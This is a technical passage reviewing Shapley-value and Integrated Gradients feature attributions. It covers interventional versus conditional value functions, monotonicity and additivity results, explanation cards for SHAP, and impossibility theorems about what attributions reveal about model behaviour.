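Model builders can also exploit the problem to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the mixed inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that such problems are a compelling reason to avoid interventional attributions. It proposes computing conditional attributions, either by training a model to fill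 in absent features realistically or by learning the value function directly.

To see what each side cares about, suppose two binary features are always equal, and compare the model $x_2$ with the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). The models give the same output on every input that can occur and differ only on the impossible input (0, 1).

| Model | Interventional attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Conditional attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
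| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional attributions can't distinguish these models, because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur. That suits someone who thinks the model's behaviour on other inputs is irrelevant, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know which features the model uses, or who expects the relationship between the two features to change in future data.

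The example also shows that a model can use a feature that doesn't matter for realistic inputs. In the second model, the interventional attribution of +0.25 to $x_1$ correctly shows that the output depends on $x_1$, but this dependence involves an input that never occurs. An analyst who wants to claim that a feature matters for realistic inputs should find two realistic inputs that differ only in that feature and for which the model gives different outputs.

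The conditional value function also has a more principled argument in its favor. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) cites a claim that the conditional approach is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and notes that the conditional average minimizes squared error. These are good reasons if $v(S)$ is meant to be the best guess at the output from the known features. They have little force against Janzing and colleagues, who want $v(S)$ to describe what happens when someone sets the inputs.

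### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither value function is right for every purpose. It recommends interventional attributions for understanding a particular model and conditional ones for learning about the relationships in the data.

A linear model of five-year mortality, trained on survey data from 25,535 people, illustrates the difference between interventional and conditional attributions. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index got no interventional attribution, but it did get a conditional one because it correlates with the features the model uses. Including it among the features that receive attributions also lowered the conditional attributions of the others.

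Chen and colleagues suggest this behaviour could be useful when a lender excludes a sensitive feature from its model but the remaining features act as a proxy for it. A conditional attribution for the excluded feature could reveal the proxy. They concede that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, would also work.

The methods were also tested on peer-to-peer loans. For each applicant, the features were ranked by attribution and set to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. But the test had to favour the interventional ranking, because the model was a logistic regression. Such a model is linear in log-odds, so a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to its mean. A second test used gene-expression data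 and a simulated drug response. The goal was to find the genes that determined the response, which is a question more about the world than about the model, and the conditional ranking recovered more of them.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes two mathematically identical cases in which a model reads $x_1$ and ignores a dependent feature $x_2$. In court, $x_1$ is a record of reoffending and $x_2$ is race, and a defendant who asks whether the model itself uses race should see an attribution of zero. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. Michiels and colleagues think a patient should see a nonzero attribution for obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and hence the predicted risk. But a conditional attribution alone can't support this argument, because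 it would be the same if obesity and heart rate merely shared a cause.

It seems best to use interventional attributions to support the claim that the model uses a feature, and conditional attributions to support the claim that learning the feature's value changes what we should expect the model to output.

### Problems with both choices

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Besides the unrealistic inputs of the interventional value function, they point to a defect of the conditional one, which is that its attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Go back to the bank whose past applicants fall evenly into the four cells, where income gets 0.20 and debt gets 0.25. Now list debt twice, once in dollars and once in euros. Under the conditional value function, knowing either column is as good as knowing both, and the attributions become:

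| Features listed | Income | Debt in dollars | Debt in euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, debt | 0.200 | 0.250 | – |
| Income, debt twice | 0.217 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

Income's attribution rises although the applicant and the score have not changed. The two debt columns together get 0.233, less than the single column got before. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers, depending on whether they list a proxy alongside the sensitive feature. With interventional attributions, a second debt column that the model doesn't use would get zero, and the other attributions would not change.

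The same sensitivity explains why Sundararajan and Najmi say that conditional attributions violate linearity. In their example, a feature $y$ gets 22.5 from the model $y^2$ and 0 from the model $x$, but 13.25 from the sum of the two models. They listed one feature for each separate model but two for the sum. If we list both features throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

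Kumar and colleagues' other criticism applies to both value functions. The Shapley value satisfies an additivity axiom, which requires the attributions for a sum of two value functions to equal the sums of the separate attributions. Without this axiom, we could divide the gap equally among every feature that has any effect. That would be useless for a linear model, since a feature with a huge coefficient would get the same attribution as one with a tiny coefficient. Additivity rules out this equal split and gives the sensible answer $b_i(x_i - E[X_i])$.

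When a model multiplies independent features that each have mean zero, Shapley values divide the output equally among them. The value function, which is the expected output given the known features, is zero until every feature is known, so each of $d$ features gets $f(x)/d$. With two features and the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though adding 0.1 to the second feature would double the output and adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1%.

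The paper's last example has a single feature, so that feature receives the whole difference between the output and the expected output. The model is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the expected output 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so the attribution is +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so increasing $x$ would lower it, although someone hoping for a higher output might take the positive attribution as a reason to increase $x$.

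Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit additive models but are a poor general measure of importance. Their examples rule out reading attributions as claims about change or direction. Attributions can still be read as claims about contribution. In the product example, knowing either feature alone doesn't change the expected output, so an equal split is a reasonable description of how the two features together account for the difference between the expected and actual outputs.

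### Splitting and combining the two

Michiels and colleagues avoid choosing by splitting each conditional attribution into two parts. When they add a feature, they first set its value while keeping the distribution of the absent features fixed. The resulting change in the average output is the direct part. They then update that distribution given the new value, and the further change in the average output is the dependent part. In the example with correlation 0.8, the unused $x_1$ has a direct part of 0 and a dependent part of 0.4, while $x_2$ has a direct part of 0.6 and a dependent part of 0.

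A non-zero direct part supports the claim that the model uses the feature, since setting a feature that the model ignores can't change the output. But the direct part is not the same as the interventional attribution, which is 1 for $x_2$. They differ because $x_2$ adds only 0.2 when it comes after $x_1$, whose value has already raised the expected output to 0.8.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) restricts the interventional value function to realistic inputs. This protects the attributions from the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but it no longer guarantees that unused features get zero attribution. For example, if two binary features are always equal and the model is $x_2$, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ leaves (1, 1) as the only realistic input. The value rises from 0.5 to 1, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.25 even though the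 model doesn't use it.

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) breaks conditional attributions down by sets of features. It defines the effect of a set as the set's value minus the effects of all its smaller subsets, and shows that the Shapley value divides each effect equally among the features in the set. In the example with correlation 0.8, $x_1$ alone has an effect of 0.8, $x_2$ alone has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of −0.8 because the two features carry overlapping information. Each feature gets half of the −0.8, so the attributions are again 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$.

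A pair of features can also have an effect because the model combines them, as in a product. Enouen and Liu call this synergy, and they use "redundancy" for effects that come from overlap. The attributions alone don't show which of the two is present.

They suggest training an additive model on the same data as a practical check. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they say, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy on that dataset. The check can detect synergy, but it misses redundancy. For example, the model $f = x_2$ passes because it is already additive, but the conditional attribution of the unused $x_1$ is still 0.4.

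## What monotonic, constant and additive dependence allow one to say

In Kumar and colleagues' one-feature example, the attribution was positive although raising the feature would have lowered the output. An interaction between two features can have the same effect. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, with features that are independent in the background data and have means 1 and 3, so that the expected output is 3. At the input (2, −1) the output is −2, and the interventional attributions are

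$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 1)(-1 + 3) = +1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-1 - 3)(2 + 1) = -6.$$

The attributions add up to the gap of −5, as they should. But $x_2$ is negative, so raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 lowers the output from −2 to −3.

The +1 is the average of the changes from learning $x_1$ first and learning it second. If $x_1$ is learned first, $x_2$ is still averaged at 3, so the value goes from 3 to 6, a change of +3. If $x_2$ is learned first, learning $x_1$ moves the value from −1 to −2, a change of −1. Only the second change uses this input's own $x_2$, and the first change is larger. At (2, −3) the two changes are +3 and −3, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0, although raising it by 1 would lower the output by 3.

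With the same background data, the linear model $g(x) = x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 2.5$ has an expected output of 3. At (2, −1), its output is −2 and its attributions are +1 and −6. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises its output by 1. Someone who sees only the output, the expected output and the attributions cannot tell the two models apart, so a claim about whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output requires further information about the model.

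Data scientists often do know something else, because they chose the kind of model. To see what such knowledge buys, fix every feature of the input except feature $i$, and write the interventional attribution as

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S} w_S\,E\bigl[f(x_i, x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] - \sum_S w_S\,v(S).$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of features that exclude $i$, the Shapley weights $w_S$ sum to 1, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ holds background values for the remaining features. The second sum doesn't involve $x_i$, so as $x_i$ varies, the attribution of $x_i$ follows a weighted average of response curves, shifted by a constant. Each curve plots the output against $x_i$, with the other features set to some mix of the input's own values and background values.

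Any shape that all these curves share carries over to the attribution. If none of them decreases, the attribution never decreases, and if all of them are flat over some interval, so is the attribution. In the product model, though, one curve has slope −1 and the others have an average slope of 3, so the attribution of $x_1$ rises by 1 per unit while the output falls by 1.

### Monotonic dependence

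Suppose that raising feature $i$ never lowers the output, whatever the other features are. Against a single reference input $r$, the attribution is a weighted average of differences of the form

$$f(x_i, x_S, r_{\text{rest}}) - f(r_i, x_S, r_{\text{rest}}).$$

None of these can be negative if $x_i$ is above $r_i$, or positive if it is below. We can therefore tell from the sign of a nonzero attribution which side of the reference the feature is on.

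*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) proves this sign rule for Shapley values with a single reference input and for Integrated Gradients. Its application is credit scoring, where lenders may require that one more past-due payment never lowers the predicted probability of default.

Background data weaken the rule, because the attribution then averages comparisons with inputs that may have higher or lower values of the feature. The sign is certain only if the feature's value is at least as high as all the background values or at least as low as all of them. If some people in the background earn more than the applicant and others earn less, the attribution to income can have either sign, even for models that are increasing in income. It is negative for a model that returns 0 up to the applicant's income and 1 above it, and positive for a model that returns 0 below the applicant's income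 and 1 from there on.

An analyst who knows that the score increases with income can say that a raise would never lower the score, whatever the sign of income's attribution. The analyst could make this claim without computing any attributions.

The sign rule can also disprove monotonicity. In the product model with reference input (1, 3), $x_1$ is above its reference value at (2, −5), but its attribution is ½ · 1 · (−2) = −1, so the output cannot be increasing in $x_1$. An attribution with the expected sign proves little, since $x_1$ has a positive attribution at (2, −1) in the same model.

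A second result still holds with background data. Sundararajan and Najmi call it demand monotonicity, a term from the economics of cost sharing. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature with the rest of the input fixed never lowers its attribution. This follows from the formula above for any background data, because an average of curves that never fall never falls either.

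The bank's model from earlier is increasing in income, and its attributions for all four kinds of applicant are:

| Applicant | Score | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, high debt | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| High income, high debt | 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| High income, low debt | 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

When an applicant with low debt moves from a low to a high income, the attribution of income rises by 0.40, from −0.20 to +0.20, but the score rises by 0.50. The attribution of debt accounts for the other 0.10, because it rises even though the debt has not changed. Demand monotonicity therefore gives the order of the two income attributions, but the difference between them isn't the change in the output.

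The gap can be much larger than this. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) extends the results to text, where a feature's values are phrases, only some of which can be ranked ("strong" is more positive than "weak", but "strong" and "solid" are hard to rank). Chen and Guo explain the output of FinBERT, a language model for financial text, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Their reference is a neutral sentence about a financial statement.

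| Company reported ... | Score | Adjective | "earnings" | "for this quarter" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strong earnings for this quarter | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| stable earnings for this quarter | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

"Strong" gets a higher attribution than "stable", in line with demand monotonicity. But the attributions differ by 0.38, while the scores differ by only 0.07. Most of the gap is offset by a higher attribution to "earnings" when it appears with "stable", because "stable" is vague on its own and needs the noun to sound positive.

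Chen and Guo take it from the ordinary meaning of "strong" that the word raises the score in every context. The positive attribution agrees with that, but it would also agree with a model in which "strong" lowers the score in one context and raises it in the others. For a sentence with few phrases it is easy to check the contexts directly. In another of Chen and Guo's examples, a language model assigns a company to an industry from a one-line description, and they print all four outputs for the technology sector:

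| Description | Probability of technology |
| --- | --- |
| a leading marketplace | 0.24 |
| a leading AI marketplace | 0.82 |
| a leading lending marketplace | 0.05 |
| a leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 |

Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. The attribution of 0.55 is the average of the two. We can state the effect in each context because we have the model's outputs. Software that computes exact Shapley values has to run the model on all these mixtures, so it could also show the outputs.

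Chen and Guo also prove that if each step up in tone adds less to the score than the previous one in every context, it also adds less to the attribution. This follows from the same averaging argument. If a phrase adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's in every context, its attribution in the first model is at least as large as in the second.

Comparing the attributions of different features in different models fails. One example uses the models $x_1$ and $0.9x_2 + x_1x_2$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). From the reference, raising $x_1$ to 1 adds 1 to the first model, while raising $x_2$ to 1 adds only 0.9 to the second. Yet the attributions are 1 and 1.4, because raising $x_2$ adds 1.9 when $x_1$ is already 1.

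Monotonicity also has to hold for the quantity the attributions divide. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, uses Shapley values to divide the risk of a model's output instead of the output. Suppose a portfolio holds two assets whose returns have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.5. The portfolio's return is the sum of the two, so it increases with each. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 9 - 3} \approx 2.65$, and Chen's formula gives 0.32 of it to the first asset and 2.32 to the second. But replacing the first asset with a riskless one would raise the risk to 3. The first asset raises the risk by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.35 when it is added second. Its attribution is the average of these two changes, so it is positive even though the asset hedges the other one.

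### Integrated Gradients and conditional attributions

Integrated Gradients obeys the sign rule but breaks demand monotonicity. Chen's 2023 paper takes a counterexample from the cost-sharing literature, $f(x) = x_1x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$ for positive features with the reference (0, 0). The output increases with both features. The attributions of $x_1$ are

$$\text{IG}_1 = \frac{x_1 x_2^2}{(x_1 + x_2)^2}, \qquad \phi_1 = \frac{x_1 x_2}{2(x_1 + x_2)}.$$

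Set $x_2 = 1$ and raise $x_1$ from 1 to 3:

| $x_1$ | Output | Integrated Gradients, $x_1$ | Shapley value, $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.375 |

This happens because Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a line that depends on the input. On the line to (1, 1), the output rises by 1/4 per unit of $x_1$, so $x_1$ is attributed 1/4. On the line to (3, 1), where $x_1$ is always three times $x_2$, the output rises by only 1/16 per unit, so $x_1$ is attributed 3/16, which is less. The Shapley value avoids this because it changes one feature at a time, so the path to $x_1 = 3$ includes the path to $x_1 = 1$ and then continues.

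Chen argues that demand monotonicity is sometimes unnecessary, using the example of a model that predicts default risk as $\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3)$, where $x_1$ counts payments more than two months late and $x_2$ counts payments one to two months late. At (1, 1) the attributions are 0.2 and 0.1. Chen reasons that at (2, 2), where the risk is capped, someone could defend an equal split of 0.15 each, which would lower $x_1$'s attribution from 0.2.

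Both methods give 0.2 and 0.1 at (2, 2). Even an equal split there wouldn't by itself violate demand monotonicity, since (1, 1) and (2, 2) differ in both features. The example therefore does little to defend Integrated Gradients.

The same function gives a better argument for Integrated Gradients. Suppose a borrower has six of the longer delays and one of the shorter. The Shapley value gives 0.25 to the longer delays, or 0.042 each, and 0.05 to the shorter one. The shorter delay looks worse, although the model never adds more risk for a shorter delay than for a longer one. Integrated Gradients gives 0.046 to each longer delay and 0.023 to the shorter one. Chen proves that Shapley values can fail in this way when one feature always matters more per unit than another, and recommends Integrated Gradients for such comparisons and Shapley values where demand monotonicity matters.

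Chen also suggests using the borrower's own earlier record as the reference input. This is a good idea because, if only one feature has changed since then, either method attributes the entire difference between the two outputs to that feature. This holds for any model to which the method applies, whether or not the model is monotonic.

Conditional attributions break demand monotonicity even in linear models. Take $f(x) = x_1 - 3x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Knowing only $x_1$, we expect $x_2$ to be $0.9x_1$, so $v_{\text{cond}}(\{1\}) = x_1 - 2.7x_1 = -1.7x_1$. In the same way, $v_{\text{cond}}(\{2\}) = -2.1x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

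$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[-1.7x_1 + (x_1 - 3x_2 + 2.1x_2)\bigr] = -0.35x_1 - 0.45x_2.$$

Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers the conditional attribution of $x_1$ by 0.35. The attribution falls because $x_2$ tends to be high when $x_1$ is high, and the decrease in output from a high $x_2$ outweighs the direct increase from $x_1$. The interventional attribution of $x_1$ equals $x_1$.

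Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model $100x + y$. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from +16.1 to −7.9. They warn that a reader could conclude the model is not monotonic. The problem disappears if the features are independent.

### Constant dependence

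If a model's output is constant over a feature's whole range, whatever the values of the other features, the feature's interventional attribution is zero. When the features are independent, the converse also holds: if the attribution is zero at every input, the output doesn't depend on the feature, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. A zero at a single input isn't enough to show this.

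This follows from the breakdown that Enouen and Liu use, in which the features in a set share its effect equally. With independent features these effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of the attribution is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{V_S}{|S|^2},$$

where $V_S$ is the variance of the effect of set $S$. The effects can cancel at one input, but their variances can't cancel, so the sum is zero only if every effect involving feature $i$ is zero.

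Constancy over an interval is more common and often more useful. Suppose a loan score is 0.2 for incomes below $50,000 and 0.8 from $50,000 up, and half of past applicants fall on each side. The expected score is 0.5. An applicant who earns $70,000 gets an attribution of +0.30 for income, yet a pay cut to $55,000 or a raise to $200,000 would leave the score at 0.8. The change claim "Your score would be the same at any income from $50,000 up" is correct and valuable to someone considering a lower-paid job, but it can't be inferred from the +0.30.

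The claim requires the interval, which is easy to get for decision trees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, collect the conditions that an input meets on its way down a tree, such as "savings above 100". Together these conditions describe a box in which every input reaches the same leaf and gets the same output. For an ensemble, the output is constant within the intersection of all its trees' boxes, although with hundreds of trees this intersection may be too small to be of much use.

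An analyst who collects the conditions for one applicant has shown constancy only for inputs that meet all of those conditions. If the applicant's debt also changes, the interval for income may no longer apply. The analyst should therefore state which features must stay fixed.

### Additive dependence

Additivity supports the most. If $f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, then learning feature $i$ replaces the average of $g_i$ with its value at $x_i$, and this changes $v$ by the same amount whichever other features are known. All orders agree, so

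$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)].$$

This holds for the interventional value function even when the features are dependent. The attribution of a feature now depends on that feature alone. Two people with the same income get the same attribution for income, and for two different incomes $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi_i(b) - \phi_i(a) = g_i(b) - g_i(a),$$

which is exactly how much the output changes when anyone's income goes from $a$ to $b$.

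Suppose the bank gave a score of 0.5 instead of 0.9 to applicants with a high income and low debt. The model would then be additive, with a high income adding 0.1 and low debt adding 0.2. Income would get +0.05 for everyone with a high income and −0.05 for everyone with a low one. The difference between these attributions, 0.10, is how much the model's score would change if an applicant's income went from low to high and their debt stayed the same. The attribution of +0.05 alone is still only a comparison with the expected score.

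In the bank's actual model, a high income has an attribution of +0.10 or +0.20, depending on the applicant's debt. Subtracting the attribution for a low income from the one for a high income gives 0.20 for applicants with high debt and 0.40 for those with low debt, but the true changes in the model's output are 0.10 and 0.50.

If $f(x) = g_i(x_i) + h(\text{other features})$, the same argument gives the same formula for feature $i$, even if $h$ isn't additive. So a change claim about income requires only that income doesn't interact with any other feature.

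If $g_i$ is also a straight line with slope $b_i$, the analyst can make per-unit claims, such as "each additional $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, at any income". If $g_i$ is curved, the change in the score depends on the feature's starting value as well as on how much the feature changes.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that SHAP attributions recover the components of a model without interactions, and that extended versions, which also assign numbers to groups of features, recover models with interactions up to the size of those groups. Because sampling in Kernel SHAP could have blurred the result, they checked it on a trained additive model with the default settings. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

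Feng and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on additive models with differentiable components when both use the same reference input. Their agreement doesn't prove that a model is additive, because they also agree on plain products such as $x_1x_2$.

Additivity is also less robust than monotonicity to a change of scale. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Differences between log-odds attributions therefore support claims about changes in log-odds, but the analyst has to run the model to state the change in probability. Monotonic and constant dependence carry over to probability, since higher log-odds always mean a higher probability and unchanged log-odds mean an unchanged probability.

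Even in an additive model, a feature's conditional attribution can depend on other features. In the model $x_1 - 3x_2$ above, the conditional attribution of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. Enouen and Liu prove that conditional SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class has no feature interactions, where redundancy between correlated features counts as an interaction. When features are correlated, some additive models fall outside any such class.

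### Checking a real model: explanation cards for SHAP

Few models in practice are exactly additive. Günther and colleagues ask how far a user can go with a model that might be roughly additive near one input. They propose "explanation cards", which accompany an explanation with checks on the model and a statement of what the reader may conclude. (They also argue that the cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.)

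Their example is a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43 years old and has an interventional attribution of −0.22 for age. The doctor wants to decide whether to trust the prediction, so the claims at stake concern the model and not the causes of heart disease. Günther and colleagues expect three readings:

| Reading | What the doctor concludes |
| --- | --- |
| Stability | Similar patients of a similar age have similar attributions for age. |
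| Extrapolation | A 53-year-old has an attribution of about zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at a greater age. |
| Monotonicity | Attributions rise with age across patients, so the predicted risk rises with age. |

The second and third come from a SHAP dependence plot, a standard chart with one dot per patient, the feature on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. In the doctor's plot, most patients aged around 43 have attributions between −0.3 and −0.1, and the attributions tend to rise with age.

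Günther and colleagues trained several models on a public heart-disease dataset and found cases where each of the three readings failed. In a random forest with 100 trees of unlimited depth, they plotted one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some neighbours were nearly the same age but had age attributions with opposite signs, so one patient's attribution could not be used to infer the others'.

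The more troubling case was a boosted ensemble of 100 shallow trees. The attributions for a patient and their neighbours looked stable and rose with age. But when Günther and colleagues varied only this patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell.

This can happen in the product model. At $x_2 = -1$, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 raises its attribution from +1 to +2, but the attribution of $x_2$ drops from −6 to −8 and the output drops by 1. A plot for $x_1$ doesn't show the change in the attribution of $x_2$. In the heart-disease model, attributions for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among neighbours who had it, so other features affected them. Günther and colleagues suggest that age might be one of these features, but they don't isolate its effect.

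To measure how close a model is to additive, they look at how much a feature's attribution varies among inputs with the same value of that feature. In an additive model it doesn't vary at all. Let $U$ be a region around the patient, and suppose that for every feature

$$E_U\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_U(\phi_j(X) \mid X_j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

Their theorem is that some additive model $g$ then approximates $f$ on $U$ with

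$$E_U\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\varepsilon.$$

The component $g_j$ is the average attribution of feature $j$ at each of its values, the curve one would draw through the dots of a dependence plot. The proof starts from the fact that the attributions and the expected output add up to $f$, so the error $f - g$ is a sum of $d$ deviations, one per feature. Squaring the sum gives $d^2$ products, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of each is at most $\varepsilon$.

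The bound grows quickly with the number of features. If there are ten features and each attribution typically differs from its curve by 0.01, then $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and the typical error could be as large as 0.1. That could be too large for a doctor interpreting an attribution of −0.22 for a patient's age.

A partial converse can rule out additivity. If an additive model stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, including on the mixed inputs that SHAP uses, then the variance above is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. So if attributions for age typically stray by 0.2 from their curve, every additive model differs from this one by at least 0.1 on some input, possibly a mixed one.

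The theorem bounds the error only on inputs that occur in the region, which limits its use for claims about changing a feature. Suppose two features are always equal there, and are 1 or 3 equally often. Suppose also that the model is $x_1x_2$ and the background consists of these same inputs. The attribution of $x_1$ is −2 at (1, 1) and +2 at (3, 3). It never varies for a given $x_1$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the additive approximation is exact on these inputs. The attribution curve suggests that raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 adds 4 to the output, but in the model it adds 2 if $x_2$ is 1 and 6 if $x_2$ is 3. The bound does not cover this change because changing one feature alone produces inputs that do not occur in the region.

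The card's other check deals with this, because it changes the feature in the model. Günther and colleagues take the 50 nearest neighbours and the box that they span. In their worked example, the patient has a score of 0.565 and the box covers men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160, along with ranges for the other features. For each neighbour, the procedure varies the age across the box, records the model's output, and shifts the resulting curve so that it passes through that neighbour's dot in the dependence plot:

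$$c_k(a) = f(a, \text{other features of neighbour } k) - f(x_k) + \phi_{\text{age}}(x_k).$$

The card draws the highest and lowest of these curves at each age as two dotted lines. If the envelope between them is narrow, the dots in the plot roughly reflect what happens when age changes. If it is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour. The envelope was narrow in the worked example and wide for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age.

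A narrow envelope on the card can contain both rising and falling curves, so narrowness alone doesn't establish a direction. The output is higher at one age than at a younger age for every neighbour if the lower line at the older age, for example 60, is above the upper line at the younger age, for example 45. A patient inside the box who isn't one of the neighbours could still be an exception.

The envelope is a valid check, but its evidence comes from running the model at different ages. The patient's own curve is enough for the doctor's second reading, because it shows directly whether the predicted risk would be higher at 53, and it takes one run of the model per age. The attributions also divide the difference between the patient's output and the expected output among the features, which the curve doesn't do.

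If the attribution of each feature $j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within a region, the output changes by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_j$, because the output is the sum of the attributions and the fixed expected output. Günther and colleagues also prove that sufficiently stable attributions are "informative" in a technical sense, which ordinary attributions of complex models are not. They leave it to future user studies to test whether doctors draw fewer wrong conclusions with a card than without one.

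## Proofs that attributions alone do not reveal how a model behaves

Every guarantee in the previous section relied on something the analyst already knew about the model, such as that the score never falls as income rises. Often the analyst has no such knowledge. Several proofs show that attributions then reveal little about how the model behaves, though each proof depends on a particular idea of what attributions are supposed to tell us.

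### Models that share attributions but behave differently

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest of the input stays fixed. The user might ask whether the output rises with the feature near that input, or whether it responds at all.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, feature $j$ gets the attribution that it would get from $f_j$ alone. The theorem does not require that the attributions for any two models add up when we add the models. Together, the two properties imply that in every additive model, each feature gets the value of its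 own function minus that function's average, as in the previous section. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. Conditional attributions can violate linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave them to future work.

The user has two candidate descriptions of the model near $x$, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and chooses between them after seeing the attributions. The specificity of the user's rule is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when the second is true. Each is the lowest such probability among all models that fit the true description, just as a significance test's error rate must hold for every possibility the null hypothesis allows.

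Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second description with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1-\tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can beat this sum if the class of possible models is rich enough:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A model class is "rich enough" if it contains models that follow either description near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models. The feature must also vary continuously around $x$, and the background data must include some values of the feature outside that neighbourhood.

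A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the model depends on one feature, which takes the values −2, 0 and 3 equally often in the background data, and we are explaining the input $x = 0$. We want to know how the output behaves between −1 and 1. The three models below differ in that range, but each is constant for inputs less than −1 and falls by 1.5 per unit for inputs greater than 1.

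| Output between −1 and 1 | At −2 | At 0 | At 3 | Expected output | Attribution at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises ($x$) | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Falls ($-x$) | 1 | 0 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| Constant (0) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The output, the expected output and the attribution are the same in all three rows, and any other feature has an attribution of zero. So a rule that returns "falls" with probability $p$ for one of these models does so for all of them. Its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

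We can also choose the attribution freely. If the slope above 1 is $\beta$ instead of −1.5, the feature's attribution is $-2\beta/3$ in all three models. With $\beta = 0$ the attribution is zero in every row, although two of the models respond to the feature. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near $x$, then changes its slope further away until the expected output yields the desired attribution. Two models that are identical near $x$ can therefore have very different attributions.

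These models are additive, since they depend on a single feature. The earlier result that additivity supports change claims doesn't apply here, because it relies on comparing a feature's attributions at two of its values, and the user sees the attributions for only one input.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

According to the theorem, no rule for interpreting SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip over the whole class of models. This does not mean that people who interpret SHAP values are right half the time. A particular rule could still do well on most of the models that people train.

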